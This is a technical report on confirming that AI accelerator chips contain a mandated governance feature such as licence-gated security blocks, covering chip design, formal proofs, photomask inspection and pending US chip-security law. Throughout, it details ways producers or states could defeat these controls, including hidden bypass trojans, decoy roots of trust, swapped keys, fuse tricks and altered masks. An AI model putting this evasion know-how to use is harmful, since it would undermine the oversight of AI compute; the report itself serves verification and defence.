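# Confirming that manufactured AI chips contain a required governance feature

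## The mandated feature and how a chip is made

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A well-known example is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon about three centimetres across. Large AI systems need thousands of these chips and only a handful of companies can make them, so some researchers and legislators want to regulate AI partly through its hardware. They could require a governance feature, which is a circuit that a law or treaty obliges chip makers to include so that someone other than the owner can verify or limit the chip's use. The circuit might report the chip's location, log what it computes, or stop it from computing without a valid licence.

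The company or state that designs, makes or packages the chips (the producer) must then show that they contain the circuit, and a regulator, treaty body or rival state (the inspector) must decide whether to believe it. Checking is hard because a chip does its ordinary work just as well without the circuit, and the parts that differ are too small to see with an optical microscope.

### A chip with ten thousand locks

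*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering up to 10,000 small "security blocks" through an accelerator. Each would control a simple piece of logic that the chip needs to work, such as an adder or a switch that sends data packets left or right.

Each block has a counter that stores its usage allowance. The counter is at zero when the chip powers on, and the block halts the logic it controls whenever the counter is at zero. Each operation the block permits lowers the counter by one. To refill it, the block generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, perhaps a domestic regulator or a group of treaty states, who signs it with a private key to create a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry and raises the allowance if the signature is valid. Old licences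 can't be reused because each is valid for only one nonce. With 10,000 blocks in each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce repeats an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. Petrie makes "off" the default state because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

The blocks use few of a chip's transistors. Most of each block is the signature checker, which has roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, the whole block has under 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an 80-billion-transistor chip.

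The number of blocks is the main defence. A thief with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and rewires circuits at very small scales, would have to defeat most of the blocks on every stolen chip without damaging the logic right beside them. This protects chips that have already left the factory, but it does much less against the producer. A designer draws the block once and copies it, so one change to the master reaches all 10,000 copies. If the producer substitutes its own public key in the master, every block on every chip will accept licences that the producer signs. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs on each chip, which helps, but a cheating producer would still need to alter only a handful of masters.

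### From description to finished package

Suppose a producer sets out to make 1,000,000 accelerators with these blocks inside. The feature could go missing at any stage of the work.

Engineers first describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, roughly a programming language for circuits, and buy some ready-made parts from other firms. Software then translates the description into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. An honest mistake at this stage can weaken the feature. Petrie recommends, for instance, that a block hold redundant copies of its usage counter so that a single edit cannot defeat it. But translation software routinely merges duplicate circuits to save space, and it may merge the copies into one counter unless an engineer tells it to leave them alone. Deliberate cheating is also easiest at this stage, because a few lines of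 text can add a debugging mode that overrides the counters.

More software then places the gates and routes the wires between them. The result is the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII or OASIS format. Engineers often make late corrections at this stage, so the final layout can differ from the description reviewed months earlier. Sending the finished file to be manufactured is called tape-out.

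A mask shop turns the layout file into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. A leading-edge chip needs several dozen. The shop adjusts many of the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, so the masks normally differ from the layout file, which makes a deliberate alteration somewhat harder to detect. Altering one mask can be enough to reconnect a wire and hold a block's "authorised" signal permanently on.

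The foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, projects these patterns onto wafers 300 millimetres across, in a process that takes months and more than a thousand steps. It processes the wafers in lots, commonly of 25. About sixty dies, or single pieces of patterned silicon, of the H100's size fit on one wafer, so a million chips need some 16,000 wafers and more than 600 lots, even if none are defective. A foundry could run a few of those lots with a different set of masks. It could also change the chemical treatment of the silicon so that a transistor with the correct shape never switches.

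Technicians test each die with electrical probes before cutting up the wafer. Large dies often have faulty regions, which producers disable by blowing fuses so that they can still sell the die. The same fuses could disable a governance feature, and a fuse deliberately left intact could keep a test mode available that bypasses it. To avoid a similar risk, Petrie's design wires the public key into the silicon, because a key written after manufacture into one-time memory cells, called antifuses, could be misconfigured by accident or on purpose. Some of the alternative block designs do depend on antifuses, so they require whoever programs the chips to be honest.

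An assembly plant then mounts the die beside stacks of memory and seals them into a package, which is the finished component. Petrie suggests hiding some security blocks in the logic layer of the memory stacks, where attackers would struggle to reach them, but the assembly plant could then leave out part of the feature by fitting ordinary memory. In the final test, the plant runs the packaged chip and sets the last fuses. A chip can pass this test with its feature active and still ship with it disabled if someone sets one more fuse afterward.

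### What the inspector has to confirm

"The chip has the feature" can mean several things, and a chip may satisfy some of them and fail others.

| Claim | What it means for Petrie's design | A chip that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | All the blocks are in the silicon | The producer left out half of them |
| It works | Each block halts its logic when the allowance runs out | A miswired counter never reaches zero |
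| It governs the functions it should | Every route for computing and moving data passes through several blocks | The blocks control the video decoder and leave the matrix multipliers free |
| Nothing bypasses it | No other circuit, mode or signal frees the chip without a licence | A secret number in the input data switches every block on |

Petrie's list of attacks has a separate entry for coverage, since an owner might rewrite a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. The proposed remedy is to audit the physical layout path by path. This is laborious, but the auditor knows what a block looks like and can trace the wires that run out of it.

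Ruling out a bypass is harder than any of this, because the inspector has no list of things to look for. The blocks use 0.5% of the transistors, and a bypass could sit anywhere among the other 79.6 billion. Engineers call a deliberate hidden change like this a hardware trojan. Running the chip and watching it cannot rule one out. If the trigger is a secret 128-bit number, a tester that tries a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A bypass can also look like an ordinary part of the chip. Ordinary chips contain scan chains, test wiring that links the storage elements so that a factory tester can set and read their contents, and a circuit that can write to any storage element can write a full allowance into a counter. To rule out a bypass, the inspector has to confirm a negative claim about the entire chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led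 study of possible treaties by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the general difficulties of checking AI agreements.

### Who might be at fault

How much any check is worth depends on whom the inspector has reason to distrust.

An honest producer who has made a mistake wants the inspector to find it, and will hand over files, explain oddities and repeat tests. Nobody has tried to conceal the mistakes, and they tend to follow patterns. A design error appears in every chip, while a manufacturing defect appears in scattered ones.

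Matters are worse when a foundry alters an honest design, but the design company can then help the inspector. It still holds the true layout file and has every reason to help compare it with the chips. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A dishonest foundry would have to work backwards from the layout, find the blocks and change them without disrupting anything else, all on a production schedule. Finding the blocks would not be very hard, however, because they are ten thousand copies of the same pattern.

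A state that controls both design and fabrication can put the bypass into the reference design itself, the agreed description of the correct chip with which the inspector compares real ones. A chip could then match the design perfectly and still contain the bypass. The state could also produce two versions and steer inspectors towards the one without the bypass. Among the United States' rivals, China comes closest to this position, since Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them. Petrie mainly aims to defend against a weaker adversary, a covert non-state project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state that may take part in design and manufacture as the "ambitious" case. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on features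 inside the chip.

### Can anyone verify a finished chip?

Researchers disagree about how much an inspector can verify once the chips exist. Pessimists point out that the most direct way to learn what a die contains is to take it apart, which destroys the chip. No known method proves that two leading-edge chips are identical and leaves both usable. If so, perhaps an inspector can trust an advanced chip only when both sides took part in making it. Harack and colleagues set out one scheme consistent with this caution, in which states would build new, narrow-purpose verification hardware, install it in data centres, and create a separate data centre that both sides have vetted. They estimate that nobody could verify rules about data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

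Baker and colleagues see more promise in the chip's own circuits than in external monitoring devices, because they think the circuits could eventually leave smaller margins of error. They also say they can outline options for detecting hardware backdoors at scale. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the manufactured chips.

Sampling avoids the pessimists' objection without refuting it, because the inspector no longer tries to prove anything about one particular chip and instead estimates how many in the whole run differ from the reference. That would be enough for many purposes. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which is 1% of a run of a million, so a few stray chips would not defeat it. The comparison with the reference is the weak point, because an image of a die shows wires and transistors,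 and someone has to establish that these match the designers' description. Baker and colleagues list this step as an open research problem, and they expect that states could circumvent verification based on chip features until work on such problems has advanced a good deal. The optimists' approach might therefore be achievable with a large effort, but even then a sample cannot expose a bypass already present in both sides' reference design unless somebody understands the design well enough to spot it.

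### The law in December 2026

Current US law does not appear to require a governance feature in AI chips. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), companies must apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence to export advanced AI chips, with no presumption of approval.

The U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act*, which was introduced in the Senate on 8 May 2025, would add a security requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page.

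The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that same month, calling the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives said privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the magazine's report on 12 November, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

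By then the bill's prospects depended on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, senators were preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to their version, despite the Chinese embassy's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That month, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the defence bill because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package, and congressional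 leaders expected to release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is not yet law, because both chambers must still pass that text and the president must sign it.

Even if enacted, the Chip Security Act might not put a new circuit into any chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee approved, which defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, as would a location check in which the chip answers a signal. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to require one for exported chips. If it required only audits, exporters could comply without changing their chips,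 and an inspector would have nothing to look for in the silicon. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to occupy ten more staff and cost $12 million through 2031. That estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not a laboratory for taking chips apart.

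## Defining the feature and agreeing on a reference design

The term "security mechanism" is too broad for a laboratory to test a chip for one. A later law might name something narrower, such as Petrie's security blocks, and forbid any chip to compute without a valid licence. Engineers would still have to translate that rule into properties, which are true-or-false statements about particular signals in the circuit. Both sides would then agree on a reference design with those properties, and a mistake in that design would undermine every later inspection.

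### From a legal duty to testable properties

For Petrie's blocks, the list might begin like this:

| Property | Way to check it on the design |
|---|---|
| While a block's allowance is zero, the adder or switch it controls produces no new output | Formal proof covering the block and the logic it controls |
| Every power-on and every reset puts the allowance at zero | Formal proof, repeated for each reset signal |
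| The allowance rises only after a valid signature on the current nonce, and by no more than a fixed amount | Formal proof, with a separate proof for the signature checker |
| Each bit of the public key comes from a fixed connection to power or ground | Tracing wires |
| Every listed route between memory and the matrix multipliers passes through at least three blocks | Path search |
| No test or debugging signal can change the allowance | Tracing wires, then formal proof with each test mode on |

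A statute would probably leave out the cap on how much one licence can add to the counter. Suppose a block permits two billion operations a second and needs a new licence every twelve hours. Each licence should then add about 8.6 × 10¹³, which fits in 47 bits. If the designer used a 64-bit counter and let one licence fill it, the block would run for almost 300 years on that licence. It would still halt at zero and have the other five properties.

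Software can search for paths by treating the netlist as a map of gates joined by wires. It gives the controlled switch or adder in each block a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero, then finds the lowest-weight route from memory to the multipliers. If that route has a total weight of three, every route passes through at least three blocks. The search stays fast even with 20 billion gates, because it visits each gate only a few times. But someone has to supply the list of start and end points, and if the list omits a bank of multipliers, the search won't check the routes to that bank.

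The inspector's list can omit the wiring that carries nonces out and licences in. Petrie treats this wiring as untrusted, so a fault there could stop a chip from working but could not let it run without a valid licence. The random number generator is harder to verify. Analysis of the logic can show that the generator feeds the nonce register, but not that its output is unpredictable. A rigged generator that repeated its nonces would let the owner reuse old licences. Petrie therefore suggests adding some blocks that build each nonce from a fixed identity number and a licence counter. Daily licences over five years would use about 2,000 antifuse bits per block. An engineer can prove that such a counter never repeats, as long as nobody cuts off the high-voltage supply that writes to the antifuses.

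### From description to layout without losing the meaning

Engineers usually write properties as assertions, short formal statements that accompany the chip's hardware description. A program called a model checker then either finds a sequence of inputs that breaks an assertion or proves that none exists.

A checker can prove by induction that a block halts whenever its allowance is zero. After a reset, the allowance is zero and the adder is halted, so the rule holds at the start. The checker then shows that if the rule holds in one clock cycle, it must hold in the next, whatever arrives on the inputs. Because this covers every possible 128-bit number, the proof can rule out a secret trigger, which running the chip cannot do.

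The assertion has to check the adder's output, though. If it checks only the block's own "halt" wire, the proof will succeed even when a bypass sits between that wire and the adder.

The main obstacle to formal verification is the number of states a circuit can be in, which doubles with each one-bit storage element. A 47-bit counter and a 128-bit nonce register together allow 2¹⁷⁵ combinations. Solvers avoid listing them one by one, but *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) still counts this "state-space explosion" among the reasons formal methods scale poorly. Engineers get around it partly by simplifying the design. For example, they can replace the signature checker with a box that may output yes or no at any moment. If the allowance changes correctly for every pattern of outputs, it also does so with the real checker. They must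 then prove separately that the real checker accepts only valid signatures.

After software translates the description into a netlist, a logic equivalence check compares the two. The checker pairs up their storage elements and joins the two circuits so that a single output turns on whenever their results differ. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that turns the output on. If it proves there is none, the netlist computes the same thing as the description.

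The equivalence check confirms what a circuit computes but not how many parts it has. It still passes if the translation software merges a block's redundant usage counters, because one counter gives the same answers as two that always agree. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a similar but legitimate case in a small processor designed by AI agents. The processor's description contained four copies of an arithmetic unit, one of which the agents had deliberately disabled, and the software removed that copy along with its 64 storage elements. The agents noticed by tracing named storage elements through to the finished layout, where 288 of 352 remained. An inspector would want the same kind of count for security blocks, since a producer could disable a few thousand of them and let ordinary software remove them from the design.

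Layout-versus-schematic comparison covers the last step. The software reads the shapes in the layout file, identifies transistors from the way the shapes overlap, and follows the metal from layer to layer to rebuild a netlist. It then compares this netlist, device by device and wire by wire, with the one the engineers meant to build. An added wire that held an "authorised" signal on would show up as a mismatch. However, the comparison checks only what the file contains. Some suppliers of ready-made blocks give the chip designer an outline and let the foundry insert the contents, so the inspector has to insist on a file with the contents in place.

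The inspector should repeat these checks with independent software, because a producer's report that everything matched is only a claim. Hickey used three checkers, each built by a different AI agent. The checkers disagreed twice, and the agents had to reconcile them byte by byte.

Rerunning the same design software on the producer's source files may not reproduce the producer's layout. Baker and colleagues note that the software may give a different result each time, because its developers gave up repeatability for speed. They also note that running it takes a lot of computing power, and quote Amazon's figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. The rerun would also lack the engineers' late corrections. A different layout would therefore not show that the producer cheated. Equivalence checks and layout comparison avoid this problem because any layout that implements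 the right circuit will pass, however the producer arrived at it.

### When the designer is the one cheating

A bypass added by the designer would pass all of these checks and end up in the layout. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often assumes that the designer is honest and the manufacturer or test company is not. If the designer might be dishonest, the inspector has to search the reference design for backdoors before relying on it.

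The simplest trick is a decoy, a governance feature that is present and works but controls nothing. Open-source designs make a decoy more convincing. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a public design for a root of trust, a small circuit that checks a chip's firmware before letting it run. Caliptra is a similar block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for data-centre chips. Anyone can read the source code of either, so a producer could put a perfect copy on a die, leave it powered and answering queries, and use a different circuit to start the rest of the chip. An inspector who compared the block with the published code would find no difference, and the block's signed attestations would be genuine. Baker and colleagues warn about this and say that the inspector must confirm that the root of trust is a working part of the chip.

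A study of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published, shows how little one can learn from examining a block on its own. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues used AI agents to examine the module that passes configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator. The module is always ready to accept requests, and the request format has no field identifying the sender. In simulation, the agents sent 31 requests without any proof of privilege. Thirty reached other units, and the test flagged each as a security violation. The last went to an unused address and ended at a dummy target. Hasan and colleagues do not conclude that NVDLA is insecure, because a circuit upstream of the module might filter requests. Likewise, the wiring around a sound governance block could make it useless.

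An inspector therefore does better to start from the function that the law governs and work backwards. With a root of trust, the inspector would find the wire that holds the main processor in reset and list every circuit that can release it. With Petrie's blocks, an engineer could take a model of the chip, set every "halt" signal permanently on, and try to prove that the multipliers never produce a new result, whatever the input or fuse settings. A decoy would fail this test quickly because the multipliers would keep working normally. A hidden trigger would also fail if the solver finished. For a whole accelerator, the solver might well not finish, so engineers would have to split the chip into pieces and prove each one under assumptions about its neighbours. Checking that those assumptions fit together is slow, and a dishonest designer would look for gaps between the pieces.

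Hickey observes that a specification must be written before the code to be a requirement, because one written afterward merely describes the code. Similarly, if the inspector publishes the properties before the producer submits a design, the producer cannot tailor them to leave room for a bypass.

Chip designers normally hold the keys that approve firmware updates, so a designer who kept them could also approve a later update that switched off any feature controlled by firmware. Baker and colleagues propose revoking those keys securely, which is a standard function of cryptographic systems. Petrie's blocks are less exposed to this risk because their rules and public key are in the circuitry.

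### What proofs and AI agents achieved in 2025 and 2026

Chip producers already do a lot of verification for their own reasons. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. They also cite a 2024 industry survey in which verification teams averaged more than 14 engineers at their peak, compared with about 12 designers. Some of this work covers security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on its GPUs' small control processors.

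AI agents have since made proofs much less work to produce. Hickey, a formal-methods specialist working evenings and weekends with consumer AI subscriptions, took five weeks in the summer of 2026 to go from an empty repository to a processor submitted for manufacture on a shared production run. No human wrote any of the circuit code or reviewed a proof. Proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step, covered the link from the specification to the circuit code generated from it. SAT-based equivalence checks covered the later links, because in August 2026 no public tool could translate arbitrary Verilog, a common hardware description language, into Lean.

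The proofs covered only part of the chip. Its first submitted version had 902 one-bit storage elements, and 288 of them (31.9%) came from artifacts that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the circuit code for the other 614 in the ordinary way. The revised design has about 11,200 logic cells and is roughly as large as one of Petrie's security blocks. An 80-billion-transistor accelerator is well over a million times larger.

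A method that handles whole families of circuits could narrow that gap. A model checker usually examines one fixed version of a circuit and returns a pass, a fail or a counterexample. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents prove theorems in Lean about circuits of adjustable size, so that one proof could cover an adder of any width, for example. Their system completed all 63 proof tasks, of which 34 involved arithmetic and the rest control logic, memory and other parts. An AI agent without the system's specialised workflow completed 92.1% and needed twice as many rounds on average. Reusing earlier proofs cut the time by 23.2%.

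Proofs in Lean suit a governance feature made of thousands of identical blocks, since engineers would need to prove the block correct only once, though they would still have to check each copy's connections. They also suit a treaty, because each side can recheck a proof with its own copy of the small checking program and need not trust the AI that found it. A bare "pass" from the producer's model checker can't be rechecked this way. However, the proof reveals the design, and the producer may object to that.

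The weak point is now the statement that the agents prove. In *CircuitProver*, an AI agent also turns the plain-English specification into formal properties, which Yang and colleagues test by exhaustively simulating small versions of the circuit. During two weeks of related mathematical work, Hickey's agents logged more than 250 errors, including claims with the wrong scope, but no incorrect proof entered the record. Zheng and colleagues note that, across the field, an assertion or proof can pass every tool's checks and still fail to capture what the designers intended. If a treaty's negotiators forget to cap the size of a licence, the agents can still prove that the chip meets the incomplete specification, and a faster proof won't reveal the omission.

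### Designs that are easier to inspect

The amount of checking depends heavily on where the feature sits. Spreading Petrie's blocks through the accelerator makes them hard to remove, but it also requires the inspector to understand the accelerator's data paths, which are among its designer's most valuable secrets. Petrie's other defences include mixing several kinds of block and drawing several layouts of the same block, both of which give the inspector more designs to verify and more patterns to recognise on the die.

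The alternative is to put the feature in a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which places a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor can read the data entering and leaving the AI chip, sign statements about that data, and optionally block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne argue that it would be easier to audit than an accelerator because it is smaller and simpler, and because its designers could publish everything about it without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Where it does not have to be fast, a producer could also make it on an older process, with larger transistors that are easier to image.

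Publishing the design would let each side compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose logic the owner configures after manufacture. FPGAs have a regular structure that is easier to check, and the owner can rearrange the logic so that a hidden trojan no longer lines up with its target. They also suggest buying processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and accepting the majority result, so that one dishonest manufacturer would be outvoted.

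The inspector can treat the AI chip itself as a black box, provided that no data can get around the guarantee processor. That is much less to establish than the absence of a bypass among 80 billion transistors. But the processor has to keep up with whatever connection it guards, and if data leaves the enclosure there, it should encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates for an H100 show how much the choice of connection matters:

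| Connection to guard | Data rate | Share of the H100's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| Direct links to other accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Link to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Guarding the network link is the cheapest option, but it gives the guarantee processor less information. A single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, whatever the larger computation is for. Checking the accelerator's arithmetic would also require a much bigger processor. The guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 main processing units. That would be difficult to achieve with an old manufacturing process, and the guarantee processor would no longer be small.

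The separate processor is also less well protected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as easier to harden physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but also a single point of failure. A producer could divert accelerators before the processor was fitted, which would be harder if both were made on the same die from the same masks. Security therefore depends heavily on the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best ones available today. They also consider putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die as a distinct, published block. That would protect its signals better, but the inspector would again have to rule out a decoy. They estimate that accelerators with such built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier AI development.

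In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes a system that doesn't require chips that both sides trust. Cankaya cites three decades in which arms-control researchers tried to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under the proposal, devices attached to the network cables of existing AI servers would compute hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can recover the data, and send them to the verifying state. An optical splitter would give the owner an identical copy of each device's output, so the owner could recompute the hashes from stored traffic and confirm that the device had sent nothing else. The verifying state could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to rerun the matching work in a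 sealed environment, where each side's own processors would check the result.

Both sides would have to inspect only the analog components, such as the splitters. The simplest splitters are glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine with a microscope. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The data centre would also need continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards, because someone could otherwise run a cable around the devices. The system covers only the servers it is attached to, so it could expose unauthorised work in a monitored data centre but, unlike Petrie's blocks, could not stop a stolen chip from being used elsewhere.

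## Checking design files and photomasks before fabrication

A governance feature inside a chip stays there if the chip is stolen, provided the producer included it. The photomasks are the earliest physical evidence that it did, and the foundry prints every die in a run from the same set. Nvidia's H100 needs 89 masks, according to Electronic Design's *GPU Software Brings New Level of Speed to Fab Chip Design* (2023), so an inspector who checks 89 patterns can learn something about every chip in a run of a million. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or addition to taking sample chips apart, though they describe both as technically ambitious.

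There may be more than 89 plates because a chipmaker can keep duplicates of some masks, and the inspector has to check every copy. The finest layers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and EUV masks need frequent cleaning. Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says in Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussion *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that the company needs duplicates to keep its machines running while it cleans or inspects the originals.

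### Committing to a file

Before the mask shop starts work, the producer computes a hash of the finished layout file and gives it to the inspector. Moving a single wire changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The producer therefore can't show the inspector one layout and later present another as the reference. A secret random number mixed into the hash stops anyone from confirming a guess about the file by hashing the guess.

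However, an inspector needs the entire file to check a plain hash. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) describes how a state could instead use a Merkle tree to reveal a list of sensitive sites one at a time. The state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, and publishes only the root. To reveal an entry later, it hands over that entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the other side recomputes the root. Every map location has a fixed place in the tree, even if the location is empty.

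A producer could also use a hash tree to commit to a chip layout. If it cut 89 layers of an H100-sized chip into squares 0.1 millimetres wide, the tree would have about 7.2 million entries, and 23 hashes (less than a kilobyte) would link any square to the root. The producer could then reveal the squares that hold security blocks and keep the matrix multipliers private. This would show that the blocks are in the file, but the inspector would still have to examine everything else to rule out a bypass.

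Rival states may also distrust each other's cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to combine two hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment is secure as long as either function is.

The producer should commit to the whole layout before anyone makes the first mask. Otherwise it could alter the upper wiring layers after learning what the inspector had checked in the lower ones. This requirement would disrupt some normal schedules. The American mask maker Photronics says in its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 that customers sometimes want the masks for the first few layers within 24 hours of sending the data.

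Once the hash is on record, the inspector repeats the layout-versus-schematic comparison on that exact file and looks for the governance feature in it.

### Why the mask looks different from the layout

Light spreads as it passes the edges of very small shapes, so a square on a mask prints as a rounded blob and nearby shapes distort one another. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Curvilinear Mask Technology for Integrated Circuit Lithography*, describe the most thorough way of correcting for this in advance, inverse lithography. Call the mask pattern ψ, the shapes wanted on the wafer φ, and the simulation of the optics and the light-sensitive coating *f*. The software looks for the mask that minimises

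‖*f*(ψ) − φ‖²

which is the total squared difference between the simulated print and the target. It simulates a draft mask, adjusts the shapes to reduce the difference, and repeats. The resulting pattern has wavy edges and extra slivers, called assist features, that are too small to print but sharpen the shapes beside them. The mask shop then makes its own correction for distortions in writing and etching the plate.

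The inspector can apply *f* to this pattern to predict the outlines on the wafer, then compare those outlines, rather than the pattern's own shapes, with the layout. The inspector can accept edges that are a few nanometres out of place but should investigate every added or missing connection, because a bypass usually requires adding or removing one.

This takes much less computing than the correction did. Nvidia estimates that correcting a typical mask set takes 30 million or more processor-hours, largely because the software simulates the pattern repeatedly. If the correction took fifty rounds, each round would take about 600,000 processor-hours, or two and a half days on 10,000 processors. Graphics chips would shorten that time. Electronic Design reports Nvidia's claim that these chips cut the correction of one H100 mask from as much as two weeks to eight hours.

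Finding a simulation that the inspector can trust is harder. Foundries tune *f* to their own machines and chemicals and have commercial reasons to keep it secret. A dishonest foundry could supply a version that predicts a certain sliver won't print, when on real wafers it does print and joins two wires. The inspector could test for this by watching the foundry print a wafer, choosing some places on it to image, and comparing the images with the prediction. Repeating the simulation at slightly higher and lower exposures would also show which slivers come close to printing.

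Chips made without EUV are also harder to check, because the foundry has to split the finest layers across several masks. The inspector would have to simulate each of a layer's masks and combine the results before comparing them with the layout. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura of the mask-software company D2S recalls that some sets had more than 100 masks before EUV arrived, and says that companies without it would have to consider three or four masks per layer to reach 7 nanometres or below. Export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, so this matters for Chinese accelerators.

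### Writing and inspecting the masks

The most advanced mask shops write the pattern with a machine that splits an electron beam into hundreds of thousands of smaller beams and switches each one on and off as the plate moves underneath. The shop then develops and etches the plate, inspects it, repairs any defects, cleans it, fits a protective membrane called a pellicle if the mask needs one, and inspects it again. Repair is a risk because a tool that can remove a stray speck or fill a gap can also add or cut a wire. The inspector's own check should therefore come after the last repair.

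Inspection machines find errors by comparing images. In die-to-die inspection, the machine compares two copies of the same chip on one mask and flags any difference. This works poorly for large accelerators because the mask has room for only one copy. The machine that exposes the wafer covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and an H100 nearly fills that area. The inspection machine could compare repeated parts within the chip, but it would miss a change to the security block's master drawing because every copy of the block would change in the same way.

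The alternative is die-to-database inspection, in which the machine works out from the design data how the mask should look and compares that with an image of the real one. Mask makers use it to find accidental defects and supply the data themselves, so a mask made accurately from a doctored file would pass. The inspector therefore has to load the corrected pattern from a file whose hash matches the producer's commitment, and that commitment needs to cover the corrected files as well as the layout. Chen and colleagues report that the file for a single layer can take up terabytes at the most advanced nodes, but a computer that hashed one gigabyte a second would get through 89 one-terabyte files in about a day.

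The machine should easily detect an added wire. Masks are normally four times the size of the printed pattern, so a wire 15 nanometres wide on the chip is 60 nanometres wide on the mask. *Future Proofing Photomask Quality for 3nm and Beyond*, a guide from the vendor Averroes, puts the smallest defects that optical machines typically detect at 20 to 50 nanometres. A cheater who only narrowed a wire might escape notice, particularly on a mask with curved shapes. Chen and colleagues say that current machines have trouble telling intended ripples along an edge from real defects, so a small deliberate change could be lost among false alarms.

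Some defects in EUV masks show up only under EUV light. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Hanamoto et al., 2024) describes a machine called ACTIS that uses this light and detects every type of mask defect that affects the printed pattern. Industry experts surveyed for *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) estimated that such machines inspected 30% of EUV masks in 2023 and predicted 63% for 2026. In October 2025, ACTIS's maker, Lasertec, released a model for chip factories (Lasertec, 2025). It works three times as fast as the original, according to AEI (2025), and factories can use it to check masks on arrival and periodically afterwards. A treaty inspector could use a factory's own machine after testing it with a mask that contains known alterations.

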